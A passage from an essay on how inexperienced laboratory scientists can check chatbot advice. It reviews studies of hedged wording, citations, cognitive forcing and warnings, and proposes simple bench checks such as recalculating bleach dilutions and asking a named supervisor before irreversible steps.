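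Participants in the multiple-choice part of Steyvers's study were supposed to use only their own knowledge and the model's answer, and they usually agreed with the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matching the model's tone to its internal probability made participants better at recognising doubtful answers but didn't improve their own answers. A beginner who works alone at night and reads "I'm not sure this is strong enough" is in roughly the same position. She is better off knowing that she has a problem, but she also needs a data sheet or someone to call.

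### When hedges become noise

A developer can most easily make sure that wrong answers carry a hedge by having the chatbot hedge nearly everything. Suppose the invented chatbot hedged 90% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. A hedged answer would then be wrong 5.3% of the time, compared with 5% for all answers. A student who learned to ignore the hedges would lose almost no information about which answers were wrong, but she would probably also ignore the rare hedge that mattered.

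Frequent hedges can also put people off. In Kim's experiment, people who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw none. One participant found the system too non-committal to trust. That reaction was sensible because the AI in the experiment was wrong half the time. With a more accurate AI, the same reaction could lead a beginner to rely on a labmate's half-remembered protocol instead. Users' dislike of hedging also gives companies a commercial reason to make their chatbots sound more certain than they should.

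Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, suggests wording such as "I am 60% confident that". It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users. Few designers are likely to have done this testing with people in their first month of laboratory work.

### Naming the doubtful quantity

A single confidence figure for a whole protocol doesn't show which steps are most likely to be wrong. The 40-statement protocol described earlier had about a 45% chance of containing no errors. If a chatbot reported that it was 45% confident in the protocol, the figure would be accurate, but the student wouldn't know whether to check the bleach or the incubation time.

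A designer could instead highlight the uncertain parts of the AI's output. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments that did this with computer code and search results, and they consider the approach promising, especially when the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. The same method could mark one volume or temperature in a recipe. But highlighting a harmless step might draw attention away from a wrong number elsewhere, so the method would need testing with errors planted in both highlighted and plain text.

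At the bench, a useful hedge would specify the doubtful quantity and where to check it. For the spill, it might read: "This assumes household bleach of about 5% and a small spill. Check the final concentration against your laboratory's disinfectant table." The student could do that in half a minute. She would also learn to ask about final concentration, which she would not learn from "I'm not sure."

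Stating what an answer depends on is also easier for a model than estimating how likely the answer is to be wrong, because current models assess their own knowledge unevenly. For example, to point out that a centrifuge speed depends on the rotor, a model only has to recognise that the student hasn't mentioned one.

As with the student's own checks, what the model flags should depend on the harm an error could do as well as on the model's confidence. If a student asks about adding bleach to a waste bottle, the answer should include a warning about the bottle's other contents, even if the model is confident about the dilution.

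## Whether citations help

When a chatbot links to a source, a student can check the answer by opening the page, finding the claim and comparing the two, but this works only if she understands the source. The link can also act as a sign of authority, so that just seeing a citation reassures her even if she never opens it.

### Trust in unopened sources

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and participants rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five bracketed numbers that showed a web address when the mouse passed over them. The addresses came from a Google search for relevant pages for some participants, while for others software picked them at random from other people's questions.

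Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. A single citation produced most of this small gain. The result is consistent with the high-school group's comments about doubting an equation that came without a source.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points, and trust was 0.268 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by only 0.126 points compared with no citations, which could easily be chance. Participants could discover that a citation was irrelevant only by moving the mouse over it, and they did so for fewer than one answer in ten. Most of the 0.268-point difference must therefore have some other cause, perhaps chance differences between the groups. The 0.394-point effect is only slightly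 larger, so it deserves some caution too.

Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and a "check" meant only seeing a citation's address. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but they may have checked those answers because they already doubted them. Participants who discovered a random citation didn't measurably lose trust in later answers, so a student who finds one irrelevant link may be no warier of the next one.

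### Sources beside wrong answers

Trust ratings don't measure whether people follow wrong advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 US adults. Some of the same researchers worked on the hedging experiment. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. Participants could open the sources but were told not to run their own searches.

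| Added to the AI's answer | People correct when AI right | People correct when AI wrong | Confidence when AI wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Sources alone helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. They also made people more confident when the AI was wrong, although more than two thirds of their final answers in those cases were mistaken. The last row is closest to what a chatbot with web search usually provides. When the AI was wrong, people who saw both an explanation and sources did about as well as people who saw a bare answer, and they were the most confident group.

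On these figures, people would get more answers right with both explanations and sources than with sources alone if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. A chatbot probably exceeds that on routine bench questions, so removing the explanations isn't an obvious remedy.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source still answered incorrectly 63.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that gap may exist because more careful people opened sources. Kim and colleagues found that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. However, they had picked three at random from a longer list, so the fact needed to answer correctly may not always have been included, and some people may have missed it when it was.

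In written comments, 29 participants also said they had gone against the AI when it gave no links. The researchers had varied the links independently of whether the answer was right, so rejecting answers without links would have led people to reject right answers as readily as wrong ones.

Readers could spot some errors without opening any sources. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with the AI 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. A beginner can make the same kind of check at the bench, for example by using a calculator to catch a chatbot's mistaken claim that one part of 5% bleach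 in a hundred gives a 0.5% solution. But participants still usually accepted the contradictory answers, so she shouldn't count on noticing such errors by chance.

### How often people look

How often people open sources depends heavily on the setting. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed browsing by 900 US adults during March 2025. People clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

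Many of those searches were presumably too trivial to need checking, and the researchers counted only the first three cited links and the next page each person visited. The 1% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often someone about to use a chemical would open a source, though it suggests that few people open sources out of habit.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, yet students moved the mouse over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to establish a reliable rate, but these students had been asked to think about accuracy. A student who just wants to finish an experiment may check references even less often.

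A large number of links can also deter readers from checking them. *Sources of Truth* (2026) counted citations in answers about mental health from ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity. The median for English answers was between 10 and 12 for each product, and answers about medication averaged 44. A beginner who received 44 links about a reagent wouldn't open them all and would have little basis for choosing among them.

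### Whether the source supports the claim

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built SourceCheckup, an automated test of whether the sources a model cites support its statements. GPT-4 wrote questions from medical web pages, split each model's replies into separate statements, and compared every statement with every source the model had cited. A statement counted as supported if at least one source contained evidence for it. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time.

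Without web access, the models produced working links only 40% to 70% of the time. Web search largely solved that problem for GPT-4, but some statements still lacked support from the cited sources. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on 800 questions. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its replies contained at least one such statement.

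An unsupported statement isn't necessarily false, since a chatbot can attach an irrelevant page to a correct fact. A student would then spend several minutes reading the page without learning whether the statement was true. The test was also generous in one way, because a reader might have to open every link to find the one that supported a statement. Answers to bench questions could be even harder to check, because the details of a laboratory method are often in a journal article behind a paywall, while most of the medical pages were free to read.

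GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may match sources to claims better. The more recent figures instead measure how often chatbots cite anything at all. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 gave citations in 97.8% of its answers about the news and was right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave them in 84.7% of its answers but was right 93.7% of the time. Six models are too few to settle how citing relates to accuracy, but a student can't choose the better chatbot by counting links. Searching doesn't guarantee a better answer either, as the lower scores with retrieval on LabSafety Bench showed.

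An unopened link, like hedged wording, is useful only if it helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and gives links with 92% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. An answer with a link is then right 95.1% of the time, so the link should hardly change how much an inexperienced scientist trusts the answer.

In *Fake It ‘Til You Make It*, from the University of Michigan Library, Sevryugina and Vargas studied two chemistry courses, whose students are closer to laboratory work. The students wrote essays with chatbots and had to verify every reference the chatbots suggested. Of 456 references, 47% had at least one fabricated element. Often only the year, issue or volume was wrong, so a reader could still find the paper, but about a quarter of the titles were also wrong.

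Of the references that students confirmed as real, 58% were relevant to the essay, though Sevryugina's summary in *Posts by Yulia V Sevryugina* gives the figure as about three quarters. Depending on which figure is right, roughly 30% to 40% of all the references were both accurate and relevant. The chatbots did better with articles in famous multidisciplinary journals than with those in specialist chemistry journals, where a student would more often look for a method.

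Although the students had attended a lecture on fabricated references and how to check for them, 49% of the final reports still contained some. Verification often took more than an hour, and some students may have run out of time or patience. Franzoni Velázquez, Huerta and Jensen (2024), in *Retracting ChatGPT*, found a similar gap between knowledge and practice among 66 students. Most could answer questions about a training video on incomplete references, but only some could then judge a sample of references. Students might take more care at the bench, where a false reference in a protocol could ruin an experiment rather than lose them marks, but they would also have less time to check.

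### A real paper about a different sample

Suppose a student wants to examine mouse liver under a microscope and first has to soak it in a fixative, a chemical that preserves the tissue. She asks a chatbot how long to soak it, and the chatbot recommends 15 minutes and cites a paper. The paper is real, and its methods section lists 15 minutes, but for a single layer of cells grown on glass. Her piece of liver is five millimetres thick, and the fixative needs many hours to reach and preserve the middle.

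| Question | What she finds | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper exist? | Yes | Anyone who can search for the title |
| Does the number appear in it? | Yes, in the methods | Anyone with access to the full text |
| What sample did the researchers use? | A single layer of cells | A beginner who thinks to look |
| Does the difference matter? | Yes, because of the thickness | Someone who has preserved tissue before |

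If she stops after the second question, she will have checked the source in the usual sense, but she will trust the wrong number more than if she had never opened the paper. SourceCheckup might also have counted the bare statement "incubate for 15 minutes" as supported, so measured support rates could include citations like this one.

The mistake may be hard to recognise later. After 15 minutes the outside of the liver is well preserved, but the centre is still decaying. If she is testing a drug, she might see damaged cells in the middle of her slide and conclude that the drug caused the damage.

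She can answer the third question without understanding the chemistry. She could list the paper's sample, its dimensions, the temperature and the fixative concentration in one column and her own in another. Perhaps the researchers used rat cells at room temperature, while she has mouse tissue in a cold room. She may not know which differences matter, but she can show the list to a supervisor, who will quickly see the problem with using a method for a layer of cells on a piece of liver.

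She could also give a chatbot the list, which would at least supply the detail missing from her first question. There is little evidence on whether the chatbot would notice such problems unprompted. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave the free version of ChatGPT an organic chemistry experiment with a planted deviation in each of five conversations. It caught three at first. It found the other two, one of which was a wrong experimental scale, after the user mentioned that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. In the scale case, though, it kept a conclusion that no longer fitted the corrected numbers. This was one instructor's small demonstration, but the scale error closely resembles the liver problem.

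Lavinda also has students judge separately whether a citation exists and whether it supports the claim. For a protocol, students also need to judge whether the source's conditions match their own.

Better design could make citations easier to check. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a chatbot interface where clicking a citation opens a panel with excerpts from the page. The student could confirm the 15 minutes at a glance, which should make her more likely to look. But an excerpt with only the sentence containing the number might omit that the cells were on glass, which the researchers had mentioned a paragraph earlier. For laboratory methods, the panel would need to show the sample as well as the time.

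### Documents that state their scope

A research paper records what one group did with its own samples, and the group had no reason to warn readers about thick pieces of liver. Manufacturers write laboratory kit manuals for strangers, so a manual usually lists the kinds of sample the kit is for and the largest amount it can handle, often with a separate time for each. If the student's sample isn't on the list, or she has twice the maximum, she can see that the instructions don't cover her case. She still needs the manual for her version of the kit, since manufacturers change their reagents.

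A safety data sheet also has a defined scope. It identifies the product and its hazardous ingredients, and a standard section lists incompatible materials. She could learn from it that the fixative is toxic and what to keep away from it, but not how long to soak a liver. If a chatbot cited the data sheet for an incubation time, the document would be trustworthy but wouldn't cover that information.

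A citation is therefore most useful to a beginner when it leads to a short document with a statement of what it covers, and she reads that statement as well as the number. A link to a laboratory dilution table would have corrected the mistake made by the student with the bleach, but a link to the Virginia Department of Health's advice on small blood spills would have seemed to confirm it if she had looked only for the number.

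## Trials of ways to make people check

A dilution table or kit manual can reveal a chatbot's mistake only if the student opens it. Taking an AI's advice can make her work look more thorough than it is. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who took the AI's advice wrote more detailed answers, but they didn't check the advice properly and missed key information. The more they relied on it, the more confident they were in themselves afterwards. Researchers have tried several ways to make people check, mostly with participants choosing answers or writing text at a screen.

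### Thinking before looking

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people before they can accept an answer automatically. A program might delay showing the AI's answer, or make people commit to their own first. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. Buçinca and colleagues ran the best-known test with AI advice in 2021. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made separate decisions.

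Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that users often found the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome. Cognitive forcing also mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. Students who dislike the delay can switch to a chatbot without one, so those who most need to be made to check may be the first to switch.

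Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants who didn't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work by Ashktorab and colleagues on LLM hallucinations as evidence that forcing can even make automation bias worse. The prompts in that work pushed people to consider their own decision first. Perhaps people who have already made some effort feel they have done their checking.

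Xu and colleagues found that people deferred somewhat more to the AI when they saw its prediction first, but a beginner who doesn't know how strong bleach should be gains little from guessing before she sees the answer. Questions about the advice itself may suit her better. Ghosh and colleagues tested such questions with 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. One set covered what the plan assumed, and another covered how the result would change if a key step were different.

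The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both sets of questions was no better and may have been worse. But participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a laboratory shouldn't choose a remedy based on which one students prefer.

A laboratory protocol is also a plan, and many of its errors are unstated assumptions. The student with the centrifuge may not be able to answer a good question like "What does this assume about my equipment?" because she doesn't know that rotors differ. A form with blanks for the rotor, bleach strength, sample thickness and waste bottle contents would help her more than an open question, and would give her the details to include in her next question to the chatbot.

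### Pointing to the doubtful answer

The simplest remedy is to tell people to be sceptical. Peters and Scharlau tried this with image-classification tasks in which the AI's advice got worse as the experiment went on. According to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a news item from their research centre, TRR 318, the warning didn't improve performance and tended to worsen it. General distrust gives people no way to tell which advice to reject, so they may reject good advice along with bad.

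Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a more specific prompt in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. They randomly divided 72 physicians with training in AI into two groups and gave them six written cases. Both groups could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and three of the six contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

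One group also received a two-part nudge. Physicians saw a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to give them a realistic starting point, and each recommendation came with a confidence rating and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces under the same title, the software averaged confidence ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise.

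Blinded reviewers scored the nudged group 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range from 1.4 to 13.9. This is encouraging because a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no measurable effect on the medical students in Kıyak's trial. The case-by-case light may have made the difference, but everyone in the nudged group received both parts of the nudge, so the trial can't separate their effects.

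It is also unclear whether the nudge led physicians to reject correct advice. The 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and flawed recommendations, and quite different effects could produce it:

| Change in score on sound advice | Change on flawed advice | Average if half the advice is flawed | Average if 5% is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +15.2 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| −5 | +20.2 | +7.6 | −3.7 |

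In the second row, the nudge would succeed in the trial but do harm in ordinary use, where most advice is right. These effects are invented, but a laboratory would need to know which row is closer to the truth before copying the method. It would also need someone to build the light, and a figure for the chatbot's accuracy on bench questions, but no such figure exists.

### Teaching people about AI

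A 20-hour training course did not stop the physicians in Qazi's first trial from doing worse when given flawed advice. The novices who used the wrong DNA fragments in Hong's trial had also had four hours of training with LLMs. Neither trial had an untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped.

Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, studied how people who know more about AI handle bad advice. Their registered protocol sets out three short programming tasks. Participants write code, see a version from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and may then revise their own. They then learn what share of a set of hidden tests each version passed. In the second task, some participants get code that refers to columns missing from the data file, because Copilot had no access to the file and supplied likely names. A chatbot that recommends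 a centrifuge speed without information about the rotor makes a similar mistake.

People who scored higher on a questionnaire about AI literacy took less advice, both good and bad, though the difference was larger for bad advice. OwnYourAI's *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, a vendor's summary whose figures need some caution, reports a sample of 542 US programmers. Advice-taking was 3.5% lower for each standard deviation increase in AI literacy, which is roughly the gap between an average participant and one who outscores five in six of the others. If that figure is right, the effect is small.

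OwnYourAI also reports that people who had received the bad code took 9.4% less advice on the next task, even though that advice was good. They knew from the test results that Copilot had failed. A single mistake can therefore cause some under-reliance afterwards, but only if people notice it.

The researchers measured AI literacy but didn't teach it. Their analysis plan allowed for coding skill, but people who know a lot about AI may also differ in many other ways, and a course wouldn't necessarily make other people behave like them. The protocol cites a study in which reading about AI made people hand over more decisions to it, by about 14 percentage points. It also cites research in which tutorials reduced overreliance when people could outperform the AI, which a novice usually can't do, at least from memory. A lesson on how LLMs work may still teach her to tell the model which rotor she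 is using, though not how strong bleach should be.

### Practice on known mistakes

Lavinda proposes a protocol closer to laboratory work, called "Known Good, Known Bad." A student copies experimental results that an instructor has verified, changing exactly one fact. The student gives each version to a chatbot in a separate conversation and asks for an ordinary evaluation. The student then tells the chatbot that a teaching assistant has found something wrong, and finally asks it to go through the data line by line. The student records what the chatbot caught and recalculates the result by hand.

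The sound version shows whether the chatbot criticises good data. In Lavinda's demonstration, ChatGPT kept the right calculation for the sound results after a prompt mentioned the teaching assistant, but also raised some speculative doubts. A student who saw only the flawed versions might conclude that challenging the chatbot always improves its answer.

One of the flawed versions shows why recalculation matters. It gave the amount of a starting material, cyclohexene, as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT used this figure and calculated that the other main ingredient, hydrogen peroxide, would run out first. It reported a yield of 51.2%, which looks ordinary, but the correct figure is about 55.5%. When challenged, ChatGPT identified the unit error but kept the 51.2%. A student who stopped there would have copied down the wrong yield.

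Lavinda reports no results from learners. The six conversations were her own, and she names testing with students as a next step. The nearest evidence is Skitka's flight experiment. Teaching people about errors cut the number of wrong directives they followed by about a third, but it didn't help with events that the aid failed to announce. Practice might similarly help students catch a wrong number without helping them notice a missing step. An instructor also needs time to prepare and verify the cases. A practice set for new laboratory members should include sound recipes, and some of the flawed ones should omit a step.

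### Asking a second chatbot

A student can compare two chatbots' answers faster than using any of these methods. The value of comparing them depends on how often both chatbots make the same mistake, and there seem to be no good figures on that for bench questions. Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong.

| | Errors unrelated | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on which the chatbots disagree | 95 | 50 |
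| First chatbot's errors among them | 47.5 | 25 |
| Answers on which both are wrong | 2.5 | 25 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.3% | 2.6% |

If the errors are unrelated, agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right, even if the chatbots always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If the chatbots share half their errors, the student still finds 25 of the first chatbot's mistakes by looking up 50 answers, which is a good use of 25 minutes. But agreement is then much weaker evidence, and she may mistake it for proof.

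Two chatbots are likely to share some errors, because companies train their models on much of the same text. A student also tends to paste the same question into both. If she leaves out the rotor, both can give her the same unsuitable centrifuge speed, and a third chatbot may do the same.

Qazi's coloured light was based on a comparison of ratings from three models, one of which had also supplied the recommendations. The researchers had inserted the errors deliberately, and the models may have found these easier to recognise than mistakes that models make on their own and have in common. The light could therefore do worse in real use than in the trial.

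She could ask a chatbot to argue with her instead of asking for a second answer. The University of Göttingen's *How Reflection Enhances Task Factuality in the Use of Large Language Models* reports that people got the best results when they reflected on their own assumptions while the AI challenged them. This probably works better for someone who can judge the challenge. A beginner would have found it hard to dismiss the doubts ChatGPT raised about Lavinda's sound data.

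### Four checks for the bench

None of these studies tested a remedy at the bench, so how their results apply there can only be inferred. They suggest that a check should be specific, take little effort and happen whether or not the student feels unsure. It should also compare the advice with something other than her own opinion or another chatbot's. Four ordinary checks nearly meet these criteria, but each misses something important.

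| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the dilution | Wrong arithmetic, wrong units | A wrong target concentration, bleach that has weakened in storage |
| Read the safety data sheet or kit manual | Incompatible chemicals, a sample the kit can't handle | An unlabelled mixture, a faulty laboratory protocol |
| Run a control for inactivation | A treatment that left many survivors, whatever the reason | A few survivors, toxic fumes |
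| Ask a named person before an irreversible step | Missing details, missing steps, the wrong method | Mistakes that the person shares |

To recalculate a dilution, the student multiplies the concentration of the stock by its share of the final volume. Ten millilitres of 5% bleach made up to a litre gives 5% × 10/1,000, or 0.05%. She has to look up the concentration she needs, 0.5%, in the laboratory's table, because the calculation doesn't provide it.

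Converting a concentration into an amount that an inexperienced scientist can picture also helps. Suppose a recipe for half a litre of agar calls for ampicillin at 100 milligrams per millilitre, a thousand times too much. That works out at 50 grams of powder instead of the correct 50 milligrams. If the bottle on the shelf holds 5 grams, she will see that something is wrong, even if she has never made an antibiotic plate.

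Reading the data sheet is the best defence against a hazard that the chatbot never mentioned. But a data sheet covers one product, and a waste bottle may hold five. The scientist needs a list of its contents, and if nobody has kept one, she shouldn't add anything until she has asked what is in the bottle.

An inactivation control is the only one of the four that tests the result instead of the instructions. It can reveal a treatment that failed because the chatbot was wrong, the bleach was old or she was in a hurry. Seeing whether a tube has turned cloudy takes little skill, but designing the test takes more, so someone experienced should write it down once for everybody. The result takes at least a day, and the treated material has to stay contained until then, so the control suits a new or altered method but not a spill. For a spill, a chlorine test strip is the practical substitute.

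Asking another person catches the widest range of errors, including those caused by giving the AI an incomplete question, because that person can look at the materials. "Ask if you're unsure" is a poor rule, since Teng's misled students felt about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. Instead, inexperienced scientists should show a specific person the recipe and the materials before they pour anything into a waste bottle or take a treated sample out of containment, however sure they feel.

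The check should name a particular person to ask, because a vague instruction to ask around is easy to skip and because having another person present may not be enough. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member made no difference to errors. An expert can also be wrong, as the staff at Dugway were about their anthrax samples, so it is better to combine this check with a control wherever a treated sample will leave the laboratory.

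### When the chatbot is usually right

Checking every piece of advice wastes time if the advice is nearly always correct. At half a minute each, checking all 40 statements in a protocol takes 20 minutes. Someone who uses 200 protocols a year would spend about 67 hours on it, mostly confirming things that were right or that the experiment would have tested anyway.

A student can leave a PCR recipe unchecked and let it fail if it is wrong, saving her checks for steps where an error would do harm before anyone noticed it, such as disinfection, inactivation and mixing chemicals. If four of the 40 statements in a protocol concern such steps, checking each for half a minute takes two minutes per protocol, or a little under seven hours a year. Running a control or talking to someone takes longer, but few protocols will need either.

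This list is based on what an error would do, so it needn't change when the chatbot improves, but the checks will seem less useful. If each statement has a 98% chance of being right, the 800 statements a student checks in a year will include about 16 errors. At 99.8% they will include one or two, and she could go for months without finding one. She may then start ticking the boxes without looking. *Who Does What?* mentions a similar problem among physicians, who can tire of alerts and stop responding to them.

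A form can make it harder to skip a check by asking for a result instead of a tick. A student can tick "dilution checked" without calculating anything, but she has to do the calculation to honestly write "final concentration: 0.5%". Someone experienced also has to decide which steps go on the form. Students may assume that any step not listed is safe, so the laboratory should add to the form whenever a near miss reveals a missing step.

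A hobbyist working alone can do the first two checks as well as anyone. The other two need a second person to write the list or look at the bottle, so he would do better to avoid procedures that require them until he finds someone to ask, perhaps at a community laboratory.
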